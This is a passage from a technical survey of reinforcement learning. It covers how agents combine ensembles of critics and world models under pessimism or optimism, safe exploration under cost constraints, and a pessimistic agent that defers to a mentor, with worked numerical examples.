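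Their own method, CBOP, uses the same weighted average but subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty. It treats the candidate for each rollout length as a noisy measurement of one underlying value. For normally distributed errors and no prior information, Bayes' rule gives an estimate μ equal to STEVE's target and a standard deviation

σ = 1/√(1/Var(y₀) + 1/Var(y₁) + … + 1/Var(y_H)).

The CBOP target is μ − ψσ, where the designer sets ψ. In the example above, σ is 1.63, so ψ = 2 would lower the target from 45.7 to 42.4.

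This σ is probably too small, because it treats the candidates as independent although they come from the same models and critics. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation in the example would be 2.67. Adding rollout lengths also shrinks σ, even when the extra lengths bring little new information. Values of ψ are therefore not comparable with values of β in the earlier sections, and a designer who changes the maximum rollout length should retune ψ.

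CBOP uses the same model throughout each rollout, mainly to save computation. The variance of the results then has two parts, one from disagreement between critics and one from disagreement between models. Jeong and colleagues found that CBOP relied on longer rollouts early in training and on shorter ones as the critics improved. It also used longer rollouts when they had trained the models for longer.

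Over five runs per dataset, CBOP had the best published score on 11 of the 18 datasets. On the 12 datasets where scores are listed for both CBOP and MOPO, a pessimistic method described below, CBOP averaged 79.3 and MOPO averaged 36.7. But EDAC, the method by An and colleagues that spreads the critics' slopes apart, averaged 77.4 on the same 12 datasets without any dynamics model. Over all 18 datasets, CBOP averaged 88.2 and EDAC averaged 86.1. CBOP thus needed pessimism to succeed, while adding dynamics models improved only slightly on a strong pessimistic method that used critics alone.

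On three Hopper datasets, CBOP's value predictions were on average between 56 and 172 below the true returns, yet all three policies scored above 100, the level of expert performance. As with critics alone, underestimating values does little harm if the ranking of actions stays roughly right.

### A penalty on the reward or a low-ranked model

Instead of lowering the final target, *MOPO* (2020) penalises the reward at every imagined step. The agent learns from

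r̃ = r − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u really bounds the error, the paper proves that the learned policy can do as well as any policy that stays where u is small. But the penalties accumulate over the task, as deductions from a critic's targets do.

Each of MOPO's models predicts a range of next states. In the 2020 experiments, u was the largest amount of noise that any member predicted, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out, so it did not measure disagreement between the models. An action with a random outcome can therefore receive a heavy penalty even when the data covers it well. Later work tried measures of disagreement in the same formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025)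 penalises uncertainty that comes from limited data and uses the method to train policies for real robots.

According to *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022), a penalty on disagreement between models has another fault. Two models may predict different next states that have the same value. For example, one may predict that a walking robot's foot will land two centimetres further left than the other does. If the robot can walk on equally well from both positions, the penalty discourages a step that the agent has no reason to avoid.

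Their method ranks models by the value of the states they predict. At each step, the agent draws N candidate models from a belief distribution, which can simply give every member of an ensemble the same probability. It calculates the expected value of the next state under each candidate and uses the kth lowest:

target = r + γ × (kth lowest of the N expected values).

With N = k = 1, this amounts to picking one model at random. With k = 1 and a larger N, it takes the minimum over the models drawn. If the models' values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54σ below the mean, the second lowest 1.00σ and the third lowest 0.66σ. The designer can therefore adjust the level of caution by changing k while keeping N fixed.

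The minimum is also less pessimistic here than it seems, because the agent may draw the same model twice. In the example with models A and B, suppose the agent draws two candidates at each step and takes the lower reward. Both draws are the model that predicts 1 in a quarter of cases, so the expected reward per step is 0.25. The total over the two steps is 0.5, halfway between the totals from averaging the two models and from always taking the lower of their predictions.

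Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure has the same effect as drawing a single model from a reweighted belief. A model whose value lies at quantile F of the belief, meaning that a fraction F of the models give lower values, has its probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

F^(k−1) (1 − F)^(N−k).

For N = 10 and k = 2, the factor peaks at the 11th percentile and falls off gradually on both sides. The agent is cautious, but its estimate does not depend entirely on one bad model. The value provably falls as N grows with k fixed, and rises as k grows with N fixed.

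In 2022, the method clearly beat earlier ones on 9 of 18 offline datasets and was competitive on the rest, without tuning for individual tasks. Jeong and colleagues did not compare it with CBOP, so the two sets of results do not show which method is better.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) analyses a related rule that uses the k most pessimistic of N models. An added model either leaves this group unchanged or replaces its least pessimistic member. With k fixed, adding models can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it, as with a minimum, so a designer who enlarges the ensemble should also raise k.

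### Why averaging leaves more to explore

Suppose a robot that learns online has ten models and a familiar action worth 80. For an untried action, nine models predict a value of 100, and the tenth predicts a fall, which is worth 20. If the robot averages the predictions, it gets 92, so it tries the action, and the result becomes training data for all ten models. If it takes the minimum, it gets 20 and stays with the familiar action.

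The chance that at least one model is badly wrong about an action grows with the size of the ensemble, so the minimum of a large ensemble rules out many good actions. A slightly milder rule can already prevent this. The second lowest of the ten values is 100, so an agent that used it would also try the action. But if the tenth model is right, both milder rules lead the agent to a fall. (Models can also help to bound a separate safety cost, which the next section covers.)

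Averaging does not give the agent any reason to look for disagreement. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, do this directly with an algorithm called MAX, which ignores the task's reward and plans towards transitions on which the models disagree. For discrete states, MAX scores each action by

u(s, a) = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the predictions,

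where entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If two models are each certain of a different next state, the averaged prediction is an even chance between two states, with an entropy of 1 bit. The individual predictions have no entropy, so the score is 1 bit. If both models instead predict the same fair coin toss, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. MAX can therefore tell a lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment, a distinction that MOPO's original penalty missed.

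MAX draws a random model for each imagined transition and uses the score as the reward. On a chain of 50 states, with left and right swapped in about half of them, MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two versions of DQN designed for exploration had tried 40% after 60 episodes. This comparison favours MAX, because the DQN agents were also trying to earn reward.

The comparison on a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze is fairer, since every method explored without a task reward. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes. By then, agents rewarded only for surprises they had already encountered were about halfway through. On HalfCheetah, models trained on data from MAX were also more useful for learning to run and to flip. Planning with the models helped in these tests, but an agent with one task and little time would still need to balance disagreement against reward.

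### Optimism favours the least accurate models

A more direct way to combine reward with exploration is to use the most favourable model at each step. Pacchiano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by replacing MBPO's random choice of model. Their agent passes each state and action through every model, takes the highest predicted reward, and continues from the predicted state to which the critic assigns the highest value.

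They split the loss of an optimistic agent in one episode into two parts:

V* − V = (V* − Ṽ) + (Ṽ − V),

where V* is the best possible return, V is the return the agent gets and Ṽ is its optimistic estimate. If these are 100, 70 and 130, the first part is −30 and the second is 60. Being optimistic makes the first part negative, but the agent still loses if its estimate is far above what its policy can achieve. Adding models tends to raise the highest prediction, which increases the estimation error.

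With neural networks, the estimation error dominated. Pacchiano and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on held-out data and found that the agent chose the least accurate ones most often. These models made the most extreme predictions, so they were the most likely to give the highest value estimate. The agent then trained mainly on data generated by these models.

To fix this, they excluded every model whose predicted return was more than a set distance from the ensemble's mean. The table shows the number of steps the agent needed to learn to balance a pendulum, averaged over ten runs.

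| Radius | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |

Adding models slowed learning in every row, whereas agents that draw models at random usually improve with more of them. The radius mattered most with ten models, where even the wide limit cut the number of steps by 45%.

With three models and a suitable radius, the agent learned the pendulum task clearly faster than MBPO and compared favourably with it on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude only that optimism can match random choice when the designer controls the variance. Even this may overstate the role of optimism, because at the best radius for the pendulum, 0.1, the agent chose the models almost equally often. This is close to random choice among models with similar predictions. Pacchiano and colleagues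 also used MBPO's published results for the comparison and did not rerun MBPO with the same three models.

### Comparisons within one agent

Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, provide a cleaner test of optimism. They used one agent and one model, a Gaussian process, which predicts a full probability distribution over the next state and reward. They then changed only how the agent draws imagined transitions from it:

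- **Mean prediction.** The agent uses the average next state and reward.
- **Optimism.** It draws a reward from the upper part of the distribution and uses the average next state that would go with that reward.
- **Optimistic sampling.** It draws the reward in the same way but also draws the next state at random.

The designer sets the optimism by choosing what share of the lowest rewards to exclude. Bayrooti and colleagues began at 10% and raised this to 30%, 50% or 70% during training. For a normal distribution, excluding the lowest 10% raises the average reward by 0.20 standard deviations, and excluding 30%, 50% or 70% raises it by 0.50, 0.80 or 1.16 respectively.

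Whether optimism helped depended on how hard the reward was to find. In a simple U-shaped maze, all three rules did equally well. In a larger maze with several dead ends, agents using the mean prediction learned nothing useful, and the strongest optimism did best. Optimistic sampling did about as well at first but later became unstable. On HalfCheetah, where rewards are frequent, using the mean prediction mainly slowed learning. The tests used ten runs per task, except for the larger maze, which had five.

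Bayrooti and colleagues also built an optimistic version of MBPO that sampled high rewards but paired them with the usual average next state. It learned less efficiently than their agent on the mazes and on a reaching task with rare rewards. A designer who adds a bonus only to the predicted reward, without linking it to the state that would produce that reward, should therefore not expect the same benefit. Their mean prediction also averages states, so its failure in the larger maze is not evidence against MBPO's random choice of model, although ordinary MBPO also learned less efficiently than their agent there.

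An agent can also treat disagreement between models differently when exploring and when training, as optimistic actor-critic methods do with critics. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) adds two changes to MBPO. In the real environment, the agent considers several variations of the actor's action and takes the one with the highest value plus a bonus for disagreement between models. In training, it gives imagined transitions less weight when the models disagree about them, but never less than half the normal weight. It therefore learns more slowly from doubtful transitions without treating them as bad.

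Together, the exploration bonus and the weighting beat MBPO on three of four simulated robots and made little difference on HalfCheetah. The bonus alone did about as well as the full method on Humanoid but worse than MBPO on Walker2d, while the weighting alone did well on Ant and Walker2d and poorly on Humanoid. Four runs per task are too few to explain this pattern, but the results are a reason to test the two changes together.

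None of these studies compares averaging, optimism and pessimism across models in a single agent. CBOP's comparison with STEVE tests pessimism against averaging on fixed data, and Bayrooti and colleagues test optimism against averaging online. Testing a pessimistic version of their agent on the same mazes would provide part of the missing comparison.

### Designs from 2026

Recent methods still use the average. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) trains several dynamics networks together with its value and reward networks, so that the value network learns to compensate for the errors of all the dynamics networks. Each rollout uses a single dynamics network throughout, and the mean and variance of the results are used for both planning and value targets. The paper reports that adding this ensemble helped the agent learn significantly faster from limited data.

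*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) keeps STEVE's inverse-variance weights for the rollout lengths but takes the median across models to reduce the influence of a single optimistic rollout. If five models give 48, 50, 51, 52 and 120, the mean is 64.2, the minimum is 48 and the median is 51. The median removes most of the effect of one extreme model in either direction, so a single model's prediction of disaster does not rule out an action. Unlike the radius of Pacchiano and colleagues, the median needs no threshold.

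*Optimistic World Models* (2026) makes the model itself optimistic by adding a training term that raises the probability of imagined transitions with better outcomes than the critic expected. This term produces the same kind of update that an actor receives for good actions, and designers can add it to existing world models such as Dreamer without an ensemble. However, with only one model, the agent cannot use disagreement between predictions to detect when the optimism has made the model inaccurate.

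## Setting the rule when there are safety constraints

Taking the minimum over reward critics prevents harm only if harmful actions earn less reward or make the critics disagree more. A walking robot that falls earns no further reward in that episode, so its critics learn low values for the steps that lead to a fall. But the delivery robot in the earlier example lost no reward when it hit people in the courtyard, and its critics all gave that route the same value, so taking the minimum did not lower it.

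The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, but then has to guess the right penalty. Suppose a short route earns 0.5 more than a safe one and leads to a collision on 3% of trips. A penalty of 10 lowers the short route's average reward by 0.3, so the robot still takes it. A penalty of 20 lowers it by 0.6, so the robot takes the safe route. A designer who wants collisions on fewer than 1% of trips cannot tell from that limit alone which penalty to use.

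### A limit on cost instead of a fixed penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit directly. The environment returns a cost at every step alongside the reward, for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to solve

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit.

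Most agents solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on cost that adjusts itself. The actor maximises the predicted return minus λ times the predicted cost, and after each round of training the agent updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)).

With a limit of 25 and a step size η of 0.01, a measured cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1 and a measured cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. λ keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds the limit. This scheme doesn't prevent violations while λ is too low, so an agent can exceed the limit many times before it settles on a policy that stays within it.

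### The cautious cost estimate is the high one

Suppose three cost critics predict that an action will lead to a total cost of 10, 22 and 34, and the limit is 25. An agent that uses the average, 22, allows the action, while one that uses the maximum, 34, rejects it. The minimum, 10, makes the action look far safer than the typical prediction does.

The pessimism coefficient β also applies to costs, but with the sign reversed, so the cautious estimate is the mean plus β standard deviations. The three predictions have a population standard deviation of 9.8, so the agent permits the action for any β up to 0.31. Taking the maximum of the three gives the same estimate as β = 1.22.

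The average cost estimate is itself biased downward, because an actor trained to keep costs low favours actions whose cost the critics underestimate, just as it favours actions whose reward they overestimate. Some upward correction is therefore reasonable even if the designer only wants accurate cost estimates.

Bootstrapping can make that correction too large, because additions to cost targets build up just as deductions from reward targets do. With an extra 0.1 per target at γ = 0.99, a policy with a true cost of 22 would have an estimated cost of 31.9, and the agent would reject it. A designer can avoid this by training the cost critics towards neutral targets and adding caution only when the agent chooses actions.

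The limit and the predictions must also be in the same units. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 25, but a critic with γ = 0.99 correctly predicts about 2.5 at the start. If the agent compares that prediction with a limit of 25, it tolerates ten times the intended cost, and neither the maximum nor the average corrects this error.

### Conservative Safety Critics

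In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built an agent around a deliberately high estimate of the risk of failure. Their method, CSC, needs only a signal that a catastrophic failure, such as a fall, has occurred. A failure ends the episode, so the signal's total over an episode is either 0 or 1, and the expected total is the probability of failure.

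CSC has one safety critic and gets its high estimate of risk from the training objective instead of from an ensemble. An extra term, which is CQL's penalty with the sign reversed, raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions stored in the data. The estimate rises most where the policy's actions differ most from what the agent has already done, which is roughly where a sufficiently diverse ensemble would disagree.

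The agent uses this estimate in two places. In training, a multiplier λ penalises the policy for predicted risk, and a limit on the KL divergence keeps each new policy close to the last. When acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and rejects it if the predicted risk exceeds

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the last round),

where χ is the failure probability that the designer allows. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it. In practice the agent draws 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not any of them passes. Taken literally, this description means that the threshold has no effect on which action the agent takes, and χ matters only through the training of the policy.

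Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ is the KL limit and ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk in any state. Overestimating the risk tightens the bound, which is the formal argument for a high estimate. But the last term is large. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it equals 1,400 times ε_C, so unless ε_C is tiny or the overestimate is substantial, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

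In 2020, the researchers tested CSC on five simulated tasks, including steering a car away from traps, pushing an upright block with a robot arm without toppling it, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. They allowed a failure probability of 3% and ran each method with four random seeds. CSC's failure rate was up to 50% lower than that of earlier safe exploration methods. Its returns were at least as high as theirs and matched those of an agent with no constraint.

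One comparison method had a safety critic that used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. Its failures also eventually fell to nearly zero, but CSC's did so much earlier. This suggests that overestimating risk directly can work better than relying on disagreement within the ensemble, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

Lowering χ reduced failures in every environment, but reward also grew more slowly. Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite often at first, and their average failures dropped below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. An agent that learns about danger only by failing has to fail a few times before its critic can predict failure. To avoid these early failures, it needs some knowledge of safe behaviour before it starts.

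### Pessimism about cost, optimism about everything else

A method can be cautious about cost without being cautious about reward. LAMBDA, a 2022 method that plans with a learned model, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that LAMBDA does not ensure safety during learning and does not deliberately find out which further policies are safe.

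The second gap matters because the best policy may be safe without the agent being able to tell. Suppose the three cost predictions of 10, 22 and 34 are for a faster way of driving, each from a plausible model. An agent that requires every prediction to be below 25 has to rule that policy out. If it drives a little faster than usual and learns more about the car, the predictions might narrow to 17, 19 and 21, which would make the faster policy permissible. An agent that only pursues reward among policies it already knows to be safe may never collect the data needed to show that the faster policy is safe.

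ActSafe starts from a set of policies that the designer knows to be safe, for example from a simulator or from demonstrations. It judges each policy by the highest cost that any plausible model predicts, and adds a new policy π to the set if some known policy π′ satisfies

(highest predicted cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D bounds how much the costs of the two policies can differ. If the known policy costs at most 20 and the limit is 25, the new policy can differ from it by up to 5.

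For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the reward and runs whichever safe policy visits the states where the model is most uncertain. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set of safe policies. As and colleagues prove that this keeps the agent safe throughout learning and produces a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes, if the dynamics and costs are sufficiently smooth and the model's uncertainty is well calibrated. Their practical version uses neural networks and can learn from camera images. On standard benchmarks, they report significantly fewer violations than other methods, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee of safety throughout learning.

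During ActSafe's first stage, an agent can perform very badly at its actual task. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid the separate stage with an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts from one safe but mediocre policy, the prior, and hands control back to it whenever the cost budget might run out. Before each action, the agent adds up

cost so far + γ^t × (pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the prior).

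If the sum is below the limit d, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 8. The models predict a further 9 under the prior policy, and their uncertainty adds 5. The sum is 22, so the agent goes ahead. Later, its accumulated cost reaches 13 and the other two figures are unchanged, so the sum is 27 and the prior policy takes over. If more data had reduced the uncertainty term from 5 to 2, the sum would have been 24 and the agent could have continued.

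The agent only has to predict the future cost of following the prior policy, not that of its own half-trained policy, which is much harder to predict. To compute the pessimistic cost, SOOPER adds a multiple of the models' standard deviation to the predicted cost at every imagined step, much as MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward.

SOOPER explores mostly inside the learned model, where an unsafe action harms nobody. Each imagined trajectory ends where the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to stay clear of the limit whenever it can do better than the prior by itself. A bonus for uncertain transitions encourages it to gather informative data, so SOOPER is optimistic about information but pessimistic about cost and about what its fallback will earn.

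Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators whose dynamics differed from the test environment, then continued learning in the test environment. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, with five seeds per task. Wherever another method also stayed within the limit, SOOPER performed at least as well. They repeated the experiment on a small real race car, controlled at 60 decisions per second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car earned about twice as much reward as it did with the prior policy and stayed within the limit throughout training.

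In the simulated tasks, "within the limit" refers to the average cost over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded it. The theoretical guarantee also concerns expected cost per episode. It assumes that the prior is safe under every plausible model and that the true dynamics lie inside the range the models consider plausible. If the ensemble's members share an error, the second assumption fails even though the members agree.

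### A reward minimum that stopped a safe agent from learning

If the agent estimates cost separately, the designer can choose the rule for the reward critics by what helps the agent learn. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) tested two such rules in an agent with three pairs of reward critics. The agent's normal rule takes the minimum within each pair and averages the three results. If the pairs predict 50 and 46, 52 and 49, and 47 and 51, the minima are 46, 49 and 47, and their average is 47.3. The alternative rule takes the minimum of all six critics, which is 46.

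The gap between the rules is larger on average than in this example. If the six critics had independent, normally distributed errors, the pairwise rule would deduct an average of 0.56σ and the overall minimum 1.27σ.

The test task was a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. With the average of pairwise minima, the agent learned to walk. With the overall minimum, its performance stayed near its starting level throughout training. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism, which fits earlier results by Kuznetsov and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues on minima over large ensembles. Even if the robot's costs were low in this case, that would not be a gain in safety, because a robot that never learns to walk also never exceeds the speed limit.

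This result comes from one task, and the researchers changed the rule in the critics' target and the actor's objective at the same time. The "average" that performed best also includes three minima. The result is therefore evidence against taking the minimum over a whole ensemble, but it does not show that a plain average of the six critics would have worked.

For cost, the same agent instead uses a single critic that predicts the whole distribution of possible costs, and the actor is trained to keep the average of the worst half low. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Keeping it low guards against rare disasters, which a maximum over several cost critics would miss once their estimates of the average cost converged.

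The agent also uses CVaR to set λ. Suppose the last four episodes had costs of 0, 10, 10 and 60, and the limit is 25. The average is 20, so the ordinary update would lower λ. The worst two average 35, so this agent raises it. The update uses measured costs, so errors in the cost critic do not affect it directly.

The researchers add random noise to the reward critics' updates to keep the critics from becoming identical. Adding the same noise to the cost critic made its estimates unstable and reduced safety. This is another reason to treat the two kinds of critic separately.

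Over five runs per task, the full agent had the lowest average cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks, including one tie. It did worse on the navigation task PointCircle1, where its reward was 47 and its cost was 19, compared with a reward of 70 and a cost of 4 for an older method. No method stayed within the strict cost limit of 0.1 on a driving simulator with random traffic.

### Optimism about cost as well

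All the methods so far estimate cost neutrally or on the high side. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that a high estimate can also keep an agent away from safe routes, and proposes ORAC, an algorithm that explores using a low estimate. Suppose two cost critics predict 4 and 8 for a route whose true cost is 4, and the limit is 5. The average of 6 rules the route out. If the agent never takes the route, the estimate stays at 6.

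ORAC extends WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the CVaR of cost. Like Optimistic Actor-Critic, ORAC shifts the behaviour policy away from the trained actor's choice. The shift is towards actions with a higher upper bound on reward and a lower lower bound on cost. For the route above, the lower bound on cost with β = 2 is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, well within the limit. The actor and critics still train in the usual risk-averse way, so the optimism affects only which data the agent collects.

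The weight on cost also changes from step to step. ORAC adds the optimistic cost estimate to the learned multiplier λ and subtracts the cost limit. If λ is 2 and the limit is 5, an estimate of 4 lowers the weight to 1, and an estimate of 7 raises it to 4.

The clearest test is a maze with two paths to the goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but in 15% of episodes a guard appears there and raises the cost to 20. The short path's average cost is 4.7, just under the limit of 5, so an agent that constrains average cost takes it. The risk-averse agents must keep the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes under the limit. Of the two paths, only the long one meets this constraint.

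WCSAC found the long path in six of ten runs, and agents that failed could get stuck without taking either path. ORAC found it in all ten. When the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long path in three runs and ORAC in eight. An agent that never reaches the goal respects its limit but learns nothing useful. Both agents also needed the help of a small bonus in a far corner, so optimism alone did not make the long path easy to find.

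ORAC's gains were smaller elsewhere. On PointButton1, where a simulated robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles, the average cost over the worst half of episodes was 11.9 with WCSAC and 9.6 with ORAC, against a limit of 10, and their rewards were nearly equal. When the limit applied to the worst quarter instead, both exceeded it, WCSAC with 11.4 and ORAC with 12.7. In a simulation of a building's energy supply, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC with almost the same worst-case cost, and both stayed within the limit.

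ORAC's optimism is a deliberate risk during training. The paper states that the method does not guarantee safe exploration and that the goal is a policy that is safe once deployed.

### When no safe action is known

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, go further and argue that aggressive exploration early on can make an agent safer over its whole lifetime. They consider a constraint that applies at every step and an agent that starts without knowing any safe action. A pessimistic agent then has no action it can take, because the worst plausible cost of every untried action is over the limit. An agent has to try some actions that turn out to be unsafe, and trying them early lets it avoid them from then on.

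Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, uses the lowest plausible cost ĝ for every action and picks the one with the highest value of

Q − Z × max(ĝ, 0),

where Q is an optimistic estimate of return and a positive ĝ means a violation. An untried action therefore counts as safe until data show otherwise. The penalty weight Z grows with every violation and is at least k in episode k. Suppose one action has an estimated return of 6 and a ĝ of 0.1, and a safe alternative has a return of 4. With Z = 10, the first action scores 5 and the agent still takes it. With Z = 100, it scores −4 and the agent takes the safe one.

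Wei and colleagues count violations strictly, so safe episodes don't cancel out unsafe ones. If an agent's cost alternates between −1 and +1 for 100 episodes, the costs sum to zero even though the agent violated the constraint in half of the episodes. A method that tracks only the sum would miss those violations. Under the strict count, LSVI-AE's total violation over K episodes grows roughly as √K. With 100 times as many episodes, the total is about ten times as large, so the average per episode falls to about a tenth. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth than √K in the worst case.

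These results apply when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, so they do not carry over directly to deep networks. The 2023 experiment was also small, with an agent crossing a ten-by-ten grid of ice with hazards over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored the hazards, with a much lower safety cost. An ordinary multiplier method learned little. Its multiplier tracked the plain sum of safety costs, and because every safe step counted as −1, a safe step in one episode could offset a hazard in the previous one.

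Neither of those two competitors explored cautiously from a known safe action, so the experiment does not show that aggressive exploration beats caution when both are possible. Earlier methods that are given a safe action for every state can stay safe with high probability from the first episode. SOOPER also depends on a safe policy, which LSVI-AE's setting rules out. The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they assume different prior knowledge.

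### Violations during training and violations of the final policy

The methods also protect different things, and a designer should compare them on the kind of violation that matters for the task.

| Method | Cost estimate while exploring | Needs a known safe policy | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | High, from an extra training term | No | Fewer failures, but many early ones |
| ActSafe | Highest over plausible models | Yes | Guaranteed under its assumptions |
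| SOOPER | High, from model disagreement | Yes | Guaranteed under its assumptions |
| Safe Langevin | Average of the worst half of outcomes | No | No guarantee |
| ORAC | Low | No | No guarantee, by design |
| LSVI-AE | Low | No | Total violation grows as √K |

If all training takes place in a simulator, constraint violations during training do no damage and only the final policy matters. The designer can therefore explore with an average or even a low estimate of cost, and use the high estimate to train and check the policy that will be deployed, as ORAC does. On a real robot, every violation during training is an accident, so a designer who has a safe starting policy should use it and rely on the high cost estimate for every action the robot carries out.

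Without such a policy, the length of the robot's working life matters too. Suppose one agent fails in 20 of its first 100 episodes and never again, while a more cautious one fails in 1% of its episodes for as long as it runs. The cautious agent will have failed about 10 times after 1,000 episodes, 20 times after 2,000, and 100 times after 10,000. A long working life therefore favors aggressive exploration, but only if the early failures are acceptable and the agent does stop failing.

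The second condition is hard to confirm. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a failure. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a failure, all run with the policy exactly as it will act after deployment.

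## Guarantees when a baseline or a mentor supplies the exploration

Pessimism prevents some exploration, and the optimistic methods in earlier sections make up for this by having the agent take more risks. In two other lines of theory, the agent stays cautious and gets the missing experience elsewhere. In one, it can hand over individual decisions to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted program. In the other, it falls back on a baseline policy whenever exploring might bring its total return too far below what the baseline would have achieved.

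### The worst case over a set of plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite. The agent gives every model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. To choose an action, it does the following:

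1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share κ of the total.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected return that any of these models predicts.
3. It follows the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

The designer sets the agent's caution through κ, which lies between 0 and 1. The paper calls it β, but it is not the pessimism coefficient of earlier sections. A higher κ includes less probable models, which lowers the worst case or leaves it unchanged. The definition takes the minimum over whole futures, each from a single model. The planning algorithm in the paper's appendix instead takes the minimum at every step, which can be more cautious.

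The agent also keeps a list of possible mentor policies, each with a probability. Before each action, it samples one world-model and one mentor policy according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X that this policy would obtain in that world. If X exceeds the agent's own worst-case value Y by more than a random positive margin, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if Y is zero, which means that every policy earns nothing in at least one plausible world.

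### Three models of a footbridge

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road it knows well or a footbridge it has never crossed. It has three world-models, and values lie between 0 and 1.

| Model | Probability | Value of the road | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bridge is sound and quick | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: the bridge is sound but crowded | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: the bridge collapses and the robot never earns anything again | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

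If the robot averages over the models, the bridge is worth 0.805 and the robot crosses it. With κ = 0.9, the robot keeps models A and B, which together hold 95% of the probability. The worst case for the bridge is then 0.7, so the robot still crosses. With κ = 0.96, it must also keep C, so it takes the road.

Now suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the mentor always using the bridge and always using the road. It defers if it draws the bridge user with either model A and a margin below 0.3 or model B and a margin below 0.1. This has probability 0.5 × (0.70 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 5.9%, or about once in 17 trips.

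If the mentor then crosses safely, the robot can rule out C and use the bridge itself from then on. If the mentor takes the road, the robot concludes that the mentor always does so, and it stops asking. Trips by road give no information about the bridge, so model C keeps its 5% and the robot never crosses, even if the bridge is really worth 0.9. It does as well as its mentor, which is all the theory guarantees.

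### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

Let E be any event that has never happened, such as the robot setting foot on the bridge. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action in its whole lifetime, where

δ = (1 − κ)/w.

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to one particular model, a "twin" of the real world. The twin behaves exactly like the real world until E happens, and then pays no reward ever again. If A is the real world in the example, C acts as its twin, so w is 0.05. The proof works as follows:

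1. Until something crosses the bridge, A and C make the same predictions. Evidence cannot favour one over the other, so A stays 14 times as probable as C.
2. Evidence rarely makes the true model look very improbable. The chance that A's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. C falls in proportion, so with 99% probability it stays above 0.0005.
3. The models that the agent leaves out hold less than 1 − κ in total. With κ = 0.9995, C is too probable to be among them.
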